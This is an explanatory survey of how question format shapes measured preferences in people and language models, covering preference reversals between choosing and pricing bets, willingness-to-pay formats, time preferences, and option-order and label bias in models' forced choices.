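The final score also weights the options differently. If two models recommend the same action and one covers 10 of 13 points while the other covers 4, their basic scores are 77 and 31. The higher score may reflect more careful reasoning or just a longer answer. A good reason that isn't among the prepared points earns nothing, even though finding unexpected reasons is one of the main advantages of an open question.

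Hao and colleagues tested eight models and found that GPT-5.1 scored highest in every category of values. They report that the benchmark is highly reliable, but if a model consistently writes long answers, it will also consistently benefit from their length. Comparing answers of equal length would help to separate the quality of a model's reasoning from how much it writes.

### Simulating opinion in free text

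Researchers also simulate public opinion by having language models play survey respondents. In *Too Open for Opinion?*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue that these simulations should rely much more on open questions. Of the 53 studies they examined from an earlier review, only 11 included any free text, and only four relied mainly on it in their evaluation.

Ma and colleagues draw much of their argument for open-ended questions from survey research. Open questions can reveal minority views that no researcher would list, and they avoid long lists for topics like occupations, which have thousands of possible answers. They also help test a questionnaire, because a free-text answer can reveal that a model interpreted a question differently than the researcher intended. Ma and colleagues add that free text makes better use of what language models can do. A multiple-choice simulation produces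 only a distribution over the researcher's categories, while free text might also capture sarcasm, hesitation and the way people justify their views.

The case for simulation is strongest in exploratory research. If a researcher wants to know what objections people might raise to a new ambulance policy, a simulation that produces fifty different objections could be useful even if nobody knows how common each one is. The researcher can then check which objections real respondents hold.

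The case for open-ended answers is weaker for measurement. Ma and colleagues suggest that written reasons help a researcher judge whether a model has captured the person it is simulating. Their example is a conservative who explains scepticism about climate change by mentioning economic priorities and shifting scientific claims. A model could write that explanation from a stereotype of conservatives, and it would sound plausible because it fits the stereotype. They also consider open simulation especially valuable for groups that are hard to survey, but researchers have the fewest real answers from those groups to compare with the simulated ones.

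Ma and colleagues also argue that open prompts reduce the influence of the researcher's framing. Open prompts do remove the influence of the answer options, but the wording of the question can still affect the answers a lot, as Yeager and colleagues' data show.

Checking a simulation also takes more work when the answers are free text. A researcher can compare simulated percentages on a closed question directly with a published poll, but an open question requires real people's written answers, and both sets have to be coded with the same codebook. If the judge makes more mistakes on people's hurried fragments than on a model's tidy paragraphs, the two populations could appear to disagree when they don't.

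Researchers could use Yeager and colleagues' experiment as a demanding test of a simulated population. They could put all four questions to simulated Americans from 2009 and check whether mentions of the environment rise from 1% to 25% while mentions of the economy fall from 49% to 10%. A simulation that reproduced the whole shift would have captured something about how people respond to questions. If it matched the public on only one of the four wordings, it might just have learned the usual answer to a familiar poll question. The model's training data may include the published results, so new wordings would make the test more convincing.

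## When choosing and pricing give opposite preferences

A price is among the simplest open-ended answers a respondent can give. It is already a number, so nobody has to code it, and the respondent's wordiness doesn't affect the measurement. If someone chooses one option but puts a higher price on the other, coding errors can't be the reason.

Consider two bets:

- The safer bet has a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
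- The long shot has a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

Suppose a safer bet offers a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while a long shot offers a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs are nearly equal, at $3.95 for the safer bet and $3.94 for the long shot. Many people choose the safer bet when asked which they would rather play, but put a higher price on the long shot when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each one. This pattern is called *preference reversal*.

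Opposite preferences from choosing and pricing violate *procedure invariance*, the requirement that equivalent ways of asking yield the same preference order. Suppose Ana says she would sell the safer bet for $3.50 and the long shot for $6. If those prices are accurate, she finds the safer bet exactly as good as $3.50 and the long shot as good as $6. She would rather have $6 than $3.50, so she should choose the long shot. If she chooses the safer bet, then either her preferences are circular or her prices don't match what the bets are worth to her when she chooses.

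### From the laboratory to Las Vegas

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic predicted this pattern before they looked for it. In earlier work they had found that a bet's probabilities mostly determined whether people chose it, while the amounts at stake mostly determined how they priced it. So in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), they paired bets with similar average payoffs, one with good odds and one with a large prize. People chose between the bets in each pair and later priced every bet separately.

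| Experiment | People | Type of price | Of safer choices, share with a higher price on the long shot | Of long-shot choices, share with a higher price on the safer bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 173 | Selling, imaginary bets | 83% | 6% |
| II | 66 | Buying, imaginary bets | 51% | 27% |
| III | 14 | Selling, real bets | 56% | 11% |

Reversals were less lopsided when people named the most they would pay for a bet instead of the least they would accept. Sellers priced the long shots at $3.56 more than their average payoff, while buyers priced them at 4 cents less.

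The third experiment used real payouts and a selling procedure that rewards honesty. Each man named a price for a bet, and then a roulette wheel determined a counteroffer. If the counteroffer was at least as high as his price, he sold the bet for the counteroffer. Otherwise he played the bet. His price affected whether he sold but not how much he received for the sale, so he had nothing to gain by exaggerating.

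Lichtenstein and Slovic also published an interview with one of these students. All three times they asked, he chose a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600. But he priced the long shot higher each time, at 500, 650 and 550 points, compared with 400 for the safer bet.

Someone with these preferences can lose points without ever playing a bet. An experimenter sells him the long shot for 550 points, lets him swap it for the safer bet he prefers, and buys the safer bet back for 400. He has lost 150 points and owns no bets, so the experimenter can repeat the trades. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 students about their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did after hearing about this *money pump*, but two insisted that their original answers reflected how they felt.

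In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas, who might be expected to do better than students. The pattern also appeared with bets that lost money on average.

### Two economists try to make it disappear

Preference reversal was awkward for economists, whose theories assume that the same values determine both choices and prices. David Grether and Charles Plott wrote in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) that they had designed their experiments to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. They listed 13 possible explanations for the reversals, including weak incentives, indifference, confusion and participants' suspicion that the experimenters, as psychologists, might be deceiving them.

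Grether and Plott paid one group a flat fee and had another group play out a randomly selected decision for money. If people had reversed their preferences because no money was at stake, the incentives should have reduced reversals. Among people who chose the safer bet, about 56% of those on a flat fee priced the long shot higher, compared with about 70% of those playing for money. Reversals in the opposite direction stayed between about 10% and 13%.

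These figures show an increase in reversals only as a share of safer-bet choices, though they are often taken to mean that incentives made reversals more common. People playing for money chose the safer bet about 36% of the time, compared with about 48% for those not playing for money. As a share of all choices, the usual kind of reversal went from about 27% (0.48 × 0.56) without incentives to about 25% (0.36 × 0.70) with them. Paying people made little difference, which was enough to refute the explanation that they reversed because they weren't trying.

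### Why prices and choices come apart

Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people price an attractive bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards. The safer bet's $4 prize needs almost no adjustment, but the long shot's $16 prize needs a large one, and people don't adjust enough. When choosing between bets, they have no obvious starting number and can compare odds with odds and prizes with prizes.

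Researchers later used the term *scale compatibility* for the general idea that an attribute influences an answer more when both use the same units. Prizes and prices are both in dollars, so prizes should influence prices more than they influence choices. Lichtenstein and Slovic had found evidence for this in their second experiment. Across 49 pairs of bets, the ratio of the two prizes correlated at 0.55 with how many people priced the long shot higher, but at −0.03 with how many chose the safer bet.

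The *prominence effect* is a related idea about choices. In 1988, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, proposed that people who are choosing favour the option that is better on the most important attribute. One of their problems concerned two road-safety programmes in a country with about 600 traffic deaths a year:

| Programme | Expected deaths per year | Cost per year |
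|---|---|---|
| X | 500 | $55 million |
| Y | 570 | $12 million |

When people chose between the programmes, 67% picked X. Others did a *matching* task, in which they filled in a missing number to make the programmes equally good. For example, someone might say that X would be as good as Y if it cost $40 million. X's actual cost was $55 million, so this answer implies a preference for Y. Only 4% of the matching answers implied a preference for X.

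X costs an extra $43 million to prevent 70 more deaths, or about $614,000 per life. A chooser can justify X simply by saying that lives matter more than money. Someone filling in a number has to decide how much money a life is worth, and so gives cost more attention. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* extends the result to other tasks. People favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute more often when choosing or judging strength of preference than when matching or when naming equivalent sums of money, with ratings in between.

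Either mechanism could produce Ana's reversal, but so could circular preferences. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, separated these explanations by adding a sure sum that lay between a person's two prices. Ana priced the bets at $3.50 and $6, so a suitable sum would be $3.80. They could then see whether people took the sum or the bet in each case:

| Long shot or $3.80? | Safer bet or $3.80? | Explanation | Share of reversals |
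|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | $3.80 | Circular preferences | 10% |
| $3.80 | $3.80 | Long shot overpriced | 66% |
| Long shot | Safer bet | Safer bet underpriced | 6% |
| $3.80 | Safer bet | Both bets mispriced | 18% |

In most cases, people would have given up the long shot for less than they had said it was worth. Tversky and colleagues concluded that reversals come mainly from failures of procedure invariance, and especially from overpricing long shots. The counteroffer procedure is guaranteed to reward honest prices only if people satisfy certain axioms about risk, so the researchers also used the prices only to determine which of two bets a person would play. Reversals remained common.

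Reversals also occur without gambling. In one experiment, people in the UK considered a four-star restaurant five minutes' drive away and a five-star restaurant 25 minutes away. Only 33% chose the five-star restaurant, but 95% of those who named prices were willing to pay more for dinner there. The researchers argued that naming a price makes people think about what things usually cost. Restaurants charge more for higher quality but not for a customer's longer drive, so the drive had little influence on the prices people named.

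### Whether the question constructs the preference

Tversky considered these effects of the elicitation method perhaps the main reason to think that people construct preferences when asked, instead of looking up values they already have. The argument goes as follows:

1. If someone has a fixed preference between two options and reports it accurately, equivalent questions will produce answers that imply the same preference.
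2. Choosing between two options and pricing them are equivalent questions.
3. People's choices and prices often imply opposite preferences.
4. These reversals mostly go in one direction, which depends on the format of the question.
5. So the format helps to create the preference that the questioner then reports.

The first four claims don't quite establish the conclusion. Ana might have a fixed preference for the safer bet, report it correctly when choosing, and then make a systematic mistake when pricing. The finding that people overprice long shots fits this account well. If this account is right, questioners should trust choices and discard prices.

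However, an irrelevant option can distort people's choices. In the restaurant experiment, the researchers gave some people a third option, a five-star restaurant 45 minutes away. It was no better than the 25-minute one and much further away, so hardly anyone should want it. Including it raised the share choosing the 25-minute restaurant from 33% to 60%, but the share pricing that restaurant above the four-star one barely changed, from 95% to 91%. Prices were the better measure in the sense that they were more resistant to an irrelevant option. But they may have been stable only because people were thinking about restaurant bills, rather than because the prices reflected what they wanted.

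So people who believe in fixed preferences need a way to tell which format reveals them. Plott offered one in 1996 with his *discovered preference hypothesis*. He argued that people have consistent underlying preferences but choose impulsively in unfamiliar situations, which would make preference reversal a result of inexperience. He thought practice, feedback and incentives help people discover what they want.

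Some evidence supports Plott's account. *The preference reversal phenomenon* (Grether and Cox, 1996) studied the effects of incentives, repetition and feedback in markets and in individual decisions. After five rounds of an auction, people's bids were generally consistent with their choices, and reversals no longer favoured one direction. The student interviews also fit Plott's account, because most students changed their answers once they understood the contradiction.

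But practice can also shape preferences. Graham Loomes and colleagues reported in 2003 that bids in repeated auctions moved towards the prices people had seen in earlier rounds. If Ana lowers her price for the long shot because others sell it cheaply, her answers become more consistent without her learning anything about herself. In 2009, Jacinto Braga and colleagues found that market experience could remove the usual reversals and then produce reversals in the opposite direction, which is hard to explain if people are just getting closer to their true preferences.

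Many important decisions also allow no practice. A voter may consider a road-safety programme only once, and few people rehearse end-of-life medical decisions. Even if twenty rounds with feedback would have led them to a consistent preference, asking them once doesn't reveal it.

### How much is noise?

Another reply is that people have a fixed preference but report it with error, as in a random utility model. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a simple version. Suppose a share p of people truly prefer the safer bet. They give the wrong answer with probability r when choosing and s when pricing, and the two errors are unrelated. Let a and d be the shares of answers where choice and price agree on the safer bet and on the long shot. Let b be the share who choose the safer bet but price the long shot higher, and c the share who do the opposite. Then

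(ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c)) = p(1 − p)

The error rates cancel because the top and bottom of the fraction both contain (1 − 2r)(1 − 2s). The largest possible value of p(1 − p) is 0.25, but the three experiments gave 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270, so no value of p fits.

This result is less decisive than it looks, because the formula becomes unstable when one task is very noisy. Suppose 88.4% of people truly prefer the long shot and price it accordingly, but choose by flipping a coin. The results would look a lot like those of the first experiment:

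| Chosen bet | Bet with the higher price | Observed | Coin-flip choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | Safer | 8.5% | 5.8% |
| Safer | Long shot | 42.5% | 44.2% |
| Long shot | Safer | 3.1% | 5.8% |
| Long shot | Long shot | 45.9% | 44.2% |

A large difference in noise between two formats can therefore produce reversals that mostly go one way. *Task sensitivity and noise* (2024), which compares choices with ratings instead of prices, similarly argues that formats differ both in how strongly answers respond to a difference in value and in how noisy they are. In simulations and experiments, more people preferred the better option when choosing than when rating. Choices typically responded more to differences in value, and ratings were sometimes noisier. An option that 80% of people choose might get the higher rating from only 65%, even though nobody's values have changed. The size of the gap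 depends partly on how finely the rating scale is divided and whether people see the options together or separately.

But random choice doesn't fit the rest of the evidence about bets. People in the first experiment rated the strength of their preferences from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), and the average was 2.94. When they chose the safer bet, their preferences were about as strong whether they later priced the long shot higher (3.10) or not (3.06). The student in the interview made the same choice three times.

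The road-safety results are even harder to explain. If each person is at least as likely to answer in line with their true preference as against it, then for 67% to choose X, at least 34% must truly prefer it, since at most about half of the others would choose it. At least half of that 34%, or 17% of all respondents, should then favour X when matching, but only 4% did.

More recently, Collins and James (2015) argue that random choice and the response format together explain reversals. Alós–Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Reversals*, found that people took longer over choices they later contradicted with their prices, as one would expect if they found the bets hard to tell apart. They attribute reversals to imprecise valuations, which make reversals likely when two options are close in value, and to overpricing, which explains why reversals usually go the same way. A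 questioner can reduce the imprecision by asking more often, but the overpricing will remain.

### Yes or no at a set price

Economists can estimate what a public good is worth by asking people whether they would pay a set price or by asking for the most they would pay. If they offer different prices to different people, they can estimate average willingness to pay from the yes/no answers. These estimates are often higher than the amounts people give when asked for their maximum. In 1993, Mary Jo Kealy and Robert Turner found that yes/no answers gave values roughly 1.4 to 2.5 times as high for reducing acid rain damage in the Adirondack Mountains, a public good. The two formats didn't differ significantly for a candy bar.

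Richard Carson and Theodore Groves (2007), in *Incentive and Informational Properties of Preference Questions*, deny that the two questions are equivalent. They assume that people think their answers might affect what happens, and that they say whatever serves them best.

Suppose a town is considering a second ambulance, and a household would pay up to $40 a year for it. The town asks whether to buy the ambulance and charge every household $25 a year, and saying yes can only make that outcome more likely. The household should say yes, because it would gain $15 a year. If the charge were $60, it should say no. At either price, the household does best by answering honestly.

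With an open question, the best answer depends on how the household thinks the town will use it:

| What the household expects | Its best answer |
|---|---|
| Everyone pays $25 if the average answer is high enough | Far more than $40 |
| Everyone pays $60 if the average answer is high enough | $0 |
| Each household pays what it says | Less than $40, if others will probably cover the cost |

A household with a stable value of $40 could therefore answer the two questions very differently. The second premise of the argument for constructed preferences fails, because the questions give the household different incentives. This favours a yes/no question, but only for a single decision with a compulsory payment. If a charity asks someone whether they would donate $25, they can say yes to encourage the charity to start the project, then leave others to donate.

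But incentives don't explain every effect of a set price. Donald Green and colleagues (1998) asked visitors to a San Francisco museum how much they would pay to protect 50,000 seabirds from oil spills. Visitors who were asked only this question named $64 on average. Others first said whether they would pay a set sum, then named their own amount. They named an average of $20 when the set sum was $5, and $143 when it was $400.

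Someone who took $5 as the likely cost and valued the birds at more than that would have had a reason to name a high amount, yet these visitors named less than those who had seen no price. It seems more likely that they were unsure what the birds were worth to them and used the first number they saw as a guide. Yes/no questions also contain a number, so we can't conclude from the incentive argument alone that answers to them are free from this effect.

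### Now or later

Researchers measure patience with similar pairs of formats. In a matching task, they might ask what amount in a year would be as good as $100 today. Someone who answers $130 has an annual discount rate of 30%. In a choice task, they ask the person to choose between $100 today and a larger amount in a year, then vary the larger amount to find where the person switches from one option to the other.

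David Hardisty and colleagues (2013), in *How to Measure Time Preferences*, compared matching with two choice methods. One offered a fixed list of choices, and the other adjusted each choice to the previous answer. The study used gains and losses of money at delays of up to 50 years. Matching gave people fewer clues about what answer the researchers expected, and its results fitted the standard hyperbolic model of discounting better. But the choice methods better predicted real-world behaviour, such as smoking and paying off credit card debt. The adjusted choices had no consistent advantage over the fixed list.

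Choices may have predicted behaviour better for some reason other than measuring patience more accurately. Smoking a cigarette or paying a bill is also a choice between options that someone else has supplied, so the same format effects may influence both the test and the behaviour. That helps a researcher who wants to predict smoking, but it may not help one who wants a discount rate for deciding how much to spend on flood defences.

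Pricing can reverse preferences over time as well as preferences over risk. In one experiment, 200 Americans considered two macarons today or three in a week. Of those asked to choose, 29% chose the three, but of those asked to name prices, 74% were willing to pay more for the three. When both delays were a year longer, 72% chose the three and 76% were willing to pay more for them. A researcher who used only choices would conclude that people are impatient about today but patient about next year, while one who used only prices would see almost no change. The analysis left out 35 people who gave both options the same price, which may be about a third of those asked for prices, so the price figures describe only people who had a strict preference.

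Tversky and colleagues reported a larger gap for sums of money. People chose the earlier, smaller payment 74% of the time, but priced it higher only 25% of the time. The researchers again attributed the gap to mistakes in pricing. *Diagnosing the causes of intertemporal preference reversals* disputes that explanation, though it found similar levels of reversal even after adjusting for how variable and imprecise people's answers were. It reports that people's choices were substantially circular, and that people overpriced both payments relative to the values their choices implied. If choices are circular, a researcher can't recover a consistent order just by discarding the prices.

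### A test with language models

In 2026, a researcher reported in a forum post that language models also reverse their preferences. The researcher tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The post describes work in progress and has not been peer reviewed, but the researcher registered the experiment's plan in advance.

The experiment used 28 pairs of bets, each with a safer bet and a long shot. In some pairs the two bets had nearly equal average payoffs, and in others one was modestly better. Another eight pairs served as controls, with one bet clearly better than the other. For each pair, the researcher asked a model which bet it preferred and what price it would sell each one for. Each of these three questions was put in a separate session so that the model couldn't see its earlier answers. The researcher asked each question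 ten times in each of three prompt formats, at each model's lowest and highest reasoning settings, for a total of 25,920 calls.

Because the answers came from separate sessions, no particular choice belonged with a particular price. The researcher therefore calculated how often a randomly selected choice and a randomly selected pair of prices would disagree. Let c be the share of answers that choose the safer bet, and v the chance that the safer bet gets the higher price, with ties split evenly. The inconsistency rate is

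c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v

If a model chooses the safer bet 80% of the time and prices it higher 35% of the time, the reversal rate is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59. The first term covers the usual reversal, where the model chooses the safer bet but prices the riskier one higher, and the second covers the opposite reversal.

A high rate of disagreement can come from noise alone, since a model that answers everything at random has a rate of 50%. The researcher therefore also reported the lowest rate possible under any pairing of the choices and prices. This minimum is the difference between c and v, or 45% in the example. For a model that answers at random, c and v would both be about 50%, so the minimum would be close to zero given enough answers.

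| Main prompt format | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency rate | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chose safer bet, priced long shot higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose long shot, priced safer bet higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Minimum disagreement | 34.2% | 27.1% |

The minimum is the best evidence that the models answer differently in the two formats. With only ten answers per question, it will be somewhat too high, because chance differences between c and v count as disagreement in either direction. But a model answering entirely at random would show a minimum of about 16% on average, well below the 27% and 34% in the table. The usual reversals were also about four to five times as common as the opposite kind. The models were seldom inconsistent on the control pairs, so they could compare bets when one was clearly better.

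More reasoning reduced inconsistency in all four models, most for Claude and least for GPT-5.5, but did not come close to eliminating it. Most of the improvement was in the overall rate. The minimum fell by only about a fifth, which suggests that extra reasoning reduced noise in the answers more than it made choices and prices agree. The models also wrote about ten times as much visible text on average at the highest reasoning setting, although Gemini improved without writing more.

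People and models may show the same pattern for different reasons. A model might give too much weight to the prize when naming a price, as people seem to. It might also have learned the pattern from published experiments on preference reversal, which the researcher couldn't rule out. Or it might price bets at their average payoff but choose cautiously, which would produce the usual reversal whenever the long shot is worth slightly more on average. This last explanation involves no overpricing, so comparing each price with the bet's average payoff would help to test it. An experimenter could also use the method Tversky and colleagues used with people, having the model choose between each bet and a sure sum between the prices it gave the two bets.

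## Option order, labels and wording in language models' forced choices

A language model's forced choices can conflict with one another because its pick can depend on which option comes first, which letter labels each option, how the researcher words the question and how the researcher reads the answer.

### Three ways to read a choice

Suppose a researcher gives a model the ambulance dilemma with the options "A. Stay with the robber" and "B. Switch to the clerk". The researcher has three common ways to find out which option the model chose.

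With *first-token probability*, the researcher takes the probabilities the model assigns to "A" and "B" as the first token (piece of text) in its reply and rescales them to add up to 1.

*Sequence likelihood* is the probability a model assigns to each whole option, such as "A. Stay with the robber". Longer options are less probable simply because they contain more tokens, so researchers usually average over the tokens.

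*Text generation* lets the model write a reply, and a person or program then works out which option it chose.

Suppose the reply begins with "Sure" 70% of the time, "B" (the clerk) 20% and "A" (the robber) 10%. The first-token method ignores "Sure" and gives the clerk 67%. But if every reply that begins with "Sure" then picks the robber, the written answers pick the robber 80% of the time.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared models' first-token choices with their written answers on 414 opinion questions from Pew surveys. The two differed 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% for the largest. Refusals caused many, but not all, of the mismatches. A sample question in the prompt also distorted the results. When its answer was "C", the largest Llama 2 model's first-token choice was "C" about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when the prompt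 only asked for a reply starting with a letter.

When Wang and colleagues shuffled the options, written answers were also more consistent than first-token choices in five of the six models. *Look at the Text* (2024), a follow-up, again found written answers more robust when they disagreed with first-token choices.

Later evidence is less favourable to written answers. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, compared all three methods on 206 questions from the World Values Survey, using openly available models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They changed the prompt's format, reversed which label went with which option, and replaced the letters with numbers. Results from all three methods changed substantially, though less for larger models. Sequence likelihood was the most stable overall. Text generation was more stable than first-token probability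 when labels and order changed in the Llama and Qwen families, but neither was consistently more stable when the prompt's format changed.

Part of the advantage of sequence likelihood may come from the arithmetic. Shen and colleagues scored an option of n tokens, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, as

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

and rescaled the scores to add up to 1. Suppose the model gives "A" 90% and "B" 10%, each option has five tokens, and the remaining tokens are almost certain once the model has produced the letter. The scores are 0.9^(1/5) = 0.98 and 0.1^(1/5) = 0.63, which rescale to 61% and 39%. If a new prompt lowers "A" to 60%, its rescaled score falls only to 52%. A shift of 30 percentage points has become one of 9. This could help explain why the distributions moved less, but not why the top-ranked option also changed less often in some models, since the averaging doesn't affect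 which of two equally long options scores higher.

Even a stable measurement of a model's values may do little to help predict how the model judges particular cases. The values that Shen and colleagues measured usually correlated at only 0.1 to 0.3 with the models' ratings of actions in everyday scenarios.

The formula used to score options by likelihood can also change a result. In *From Retrieval to Weights*, Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026) trained each copy of a small model on web pages that one person had visited, then checked whether the copy picked the same answers to knowledge questions as that person. Training raised agreement by 5 percentage points when they scored options by average likelihood. When they corrected for how probable each answer was without the question, training lowered agreement by 0.8 points, which was not significant.

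### Position, label or preference

If a model picks "A. Robber" over "B. Clerk", it might favour the robber, the first position or the letter A. Swapping the two patients tests for a preference but can't separate the other two explanations, because A still comes first. The researcher also has to move the letters:

| Listed first | Listed second | Always picks first position | Always picks "A" | Always picks robber |
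|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Robber | B. Clerk | Robber | Robber | Robber |
| A. Clerk | B. Robber | Clerk | Clerk | Robber |
| B. Robber | A. Clerk | Robber | Clerk | Robber |
| B. Clerk | A. Robber | Clerk | Robber | Robber |

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from the American Community Survey to 43 models, the most recent being GPT-4 and Llama 3. They read the first-token probabilities. Every model showed a substantial bias towards "A", even when "A" was not listed first.

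They then averaged each model's answers over different orders of the options. For base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions, the averaged answers were close to uniform on every question. The American public's answers vary more from question to question. People split almost evenly by sex, but most say they have not given birth in the past year. GPT-4 came closest to the census figures, but its answers were nearer to them than to a uniform split on only six of the 25 questions.

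This matters for claims that a model represents a particular group's opinions, because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models seemed most similar to whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers. Near-random answers to census questions are perhaps unsurprising, since a language model has no sex or employment status. That explanation is weaker for opinion surveys, where the same pattern appeared.

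Researchers still disagree about whether label bias or position bias matters more. *GYROval* (2026) cites evidence that labels matter more, and describes the size of order effects as well established but their direction as disputed. The more recent models in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) favoured the first option by an average of only 2.1 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini was an exception, favouring the first option by 15.8 points in one type of question, but the last option by 12.9 points in forced choices and 23.3 points in yes/no questions.

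Option order affects people's answers too. *GYROval* notes that people tend to favour the first options when they read a list and the last when they hear it. The size of the effect is harder to compare between people and models. A pollster usually shows each person one order and compares two groups, so a shift of 5 points means that at least 5% of people would have answered differently with the other order. A single model can answer in both orders, and its shift on one question can be anything up to 100 points. A direct comparison would require people and models to answer the same questions in both orders.

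### How averaging hides the problem

The usual remedy is *counterbalancing*, in which the researcher presents the options in every order and averages the answers. To see what this does, add a position bonus b to the random utility model. If d is how much more the model values the robber than the clerk, the chance that it picks the robber is

1 / (1 + exp(−(d + b))) when the robber comes first, and

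1 / (1 + exp(−(d − b))) when the robber comes second.

| Model | Robber first | Robber second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent, no position bias | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the first option | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Mild preference for the robber, strong position bias (d = 1, b = 6) | 99.9% | 0.7% | 50.3% |
| Strong preference for the robber, mild position bias (d = 3, b = 1) | 98% | 88% | 93% |

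Counterbalancing works well for the model in the last row. But it gives the first three models almost identical scores, even though one of them would pick the robber 73% of the time if position had no effect. So researchers need to report results for each order as well as the average.

Results for each order also give an estimate of the preference. Suppose the model picks the robber 80% of the time when he comes first and 40% when he comes second. The log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41. Their average is d = 0.49, and half their difference is b = 0.90. Without the bonus, the model would pick the robber about 62% of the time. This doesn't work for a model that picks the robber in 20 of 20 trials and then 0 of 20, because the data show only that b is large and d is smaller.

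Pooling answers across questions also hides order effects. If a model always answers "A" to half of the dilemmas and always "B" to the rest, it chooses each letter equally often, yet all its answers change when the options swap places. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) therefore distinguishes a general preference for certain letters from sensitivity to order on individual questions. For example, in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), using a single order changed the model's overall rate of abstaining by just 0.21 percentage points, but 7.8% of items switched between an answer and an abstention depending on option position.

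Researchers can also estimate how much a model favours each letter and divide its answer probabilities by that estimate. In the model above, this means subtracting the same b from every question. Using the same b wouldn't work across question types for GPT-5 mini, because its bias changed direction between them.

### Position lock in nine models

In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) found what seems to be this problem in models on the market in July 2026. They wrote 18 dilemmas in Korean, each a trade-off between two values, such as loyalty and fairness or candour and care. No law or safety rule settled any of them. Each model answered every dilemma 40 times with a single letter, 20 times in each option order.

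Won and colleagues calculated how far a model's choices were from an even split. If P is the share of answers that favour one side of a dilemma, the concentration is 2 × |P − 0.5|, which is 0 for an even split and 1 if the model always picks the same side. They also counted *position-locked* dilemmas, where the model chose the same letter most often in both option orders.

| Model | Average concentration | Locked dilemmas out of 18 |
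|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.06 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 | 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.77 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.78 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.79 | 3 |
| Grok-3 | 0.79 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.95 | 0 |

In a dilemma about fairness and overall benefit, Opus answered "B" 20 times out of 20 in both orders. Its choice of value reversed completely when the order changed, so the counterbalanced score was exactly 50%. Someone who saw only the concentration scores would miss this and might conclude that DeepSeek and Opus had no strong views. The correlation between concentration and locking was −0.986, though Won and colleagues rightly treat this as mostly a consequence of the definitions, since a locked dilemma must have a score near 50%.

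Some locking happens by chance. An indifferent model has a 41.2% chance of giving mostly "A" in 20 answers and the same chance of giving mostly "B". The chance of the same majority in both orders is therefore 2 × 0.412² = 34%, or about six dilemmas out of 18. DeepSeek and Opus are clearly above this level, but Won and colleagues consider Sonnet's nine locked dilemmas inconclusive, which may be too cautious. Sonnet's nine unlocked dilemmas had an average concentration of 0.87, so it was plainly not indifferent about most of them. If Sonnet was indifferent only about the nine locked dilemmas, chance would lock about three of them.

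The researchers then retested the three least concentrated models by sending the dilemmas directly to the developers' programming interfaces (APIs). The original tests had used the companies' or third parties' client software, which can add its own instructions to the prompt. The researchers also tried letting the models reason before answering. The table gives average concentration, with the number of locked dilemmas in brackets.

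| Model | Client software | API | API with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 (11) | 0.66 (7) | 0.64 (4) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 (9) | 0.79 (5) | 0.67 (3) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.06 (18) | No answer without reasoning | 0.63 (4) |

For the two Claude models, most of the increase in concentration came from changing the software while reasoning stayed off. Allowing reasoning then reduced locking further. Adding a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) like those AI agents use also shifted both models' answers, but it didn't reproduce the answers Opus gave through the client. So a client's instructions can change a model's apparent values, but it isn't clear what in this client did so.

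The means of access also affected refusals. Opus declined to give a letter in 74 of 720 API trials, often with the explanation that the answer depended too much on the situation, but it never refused through the client. In a separate run, the added system prompt cut its refusals from 85 to 0. Trials run through a client can therefore understate how often a model refuses elsewhere.

When Won and colleagues translated the dilemmas into English, the average change in P was between 0.15 and 0.26 for the eight models they compared, and each model changed sides on two to six dilemmas. When Opus was allowed to reason, it did so in 562 of 720 English trials but only 150 of 717 Korean ones.

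Some findings were more robust. Position lock can't explain why two models clearly favour opposite sides of a dilemma, because a locked model's average is near 50%. Dilemmas of this kind accounted for 73% to 88% of the measured distance between Grok-3 and five other models. The finding that Haiku was more concentrated than Opus also held in both languages and with every type of access.

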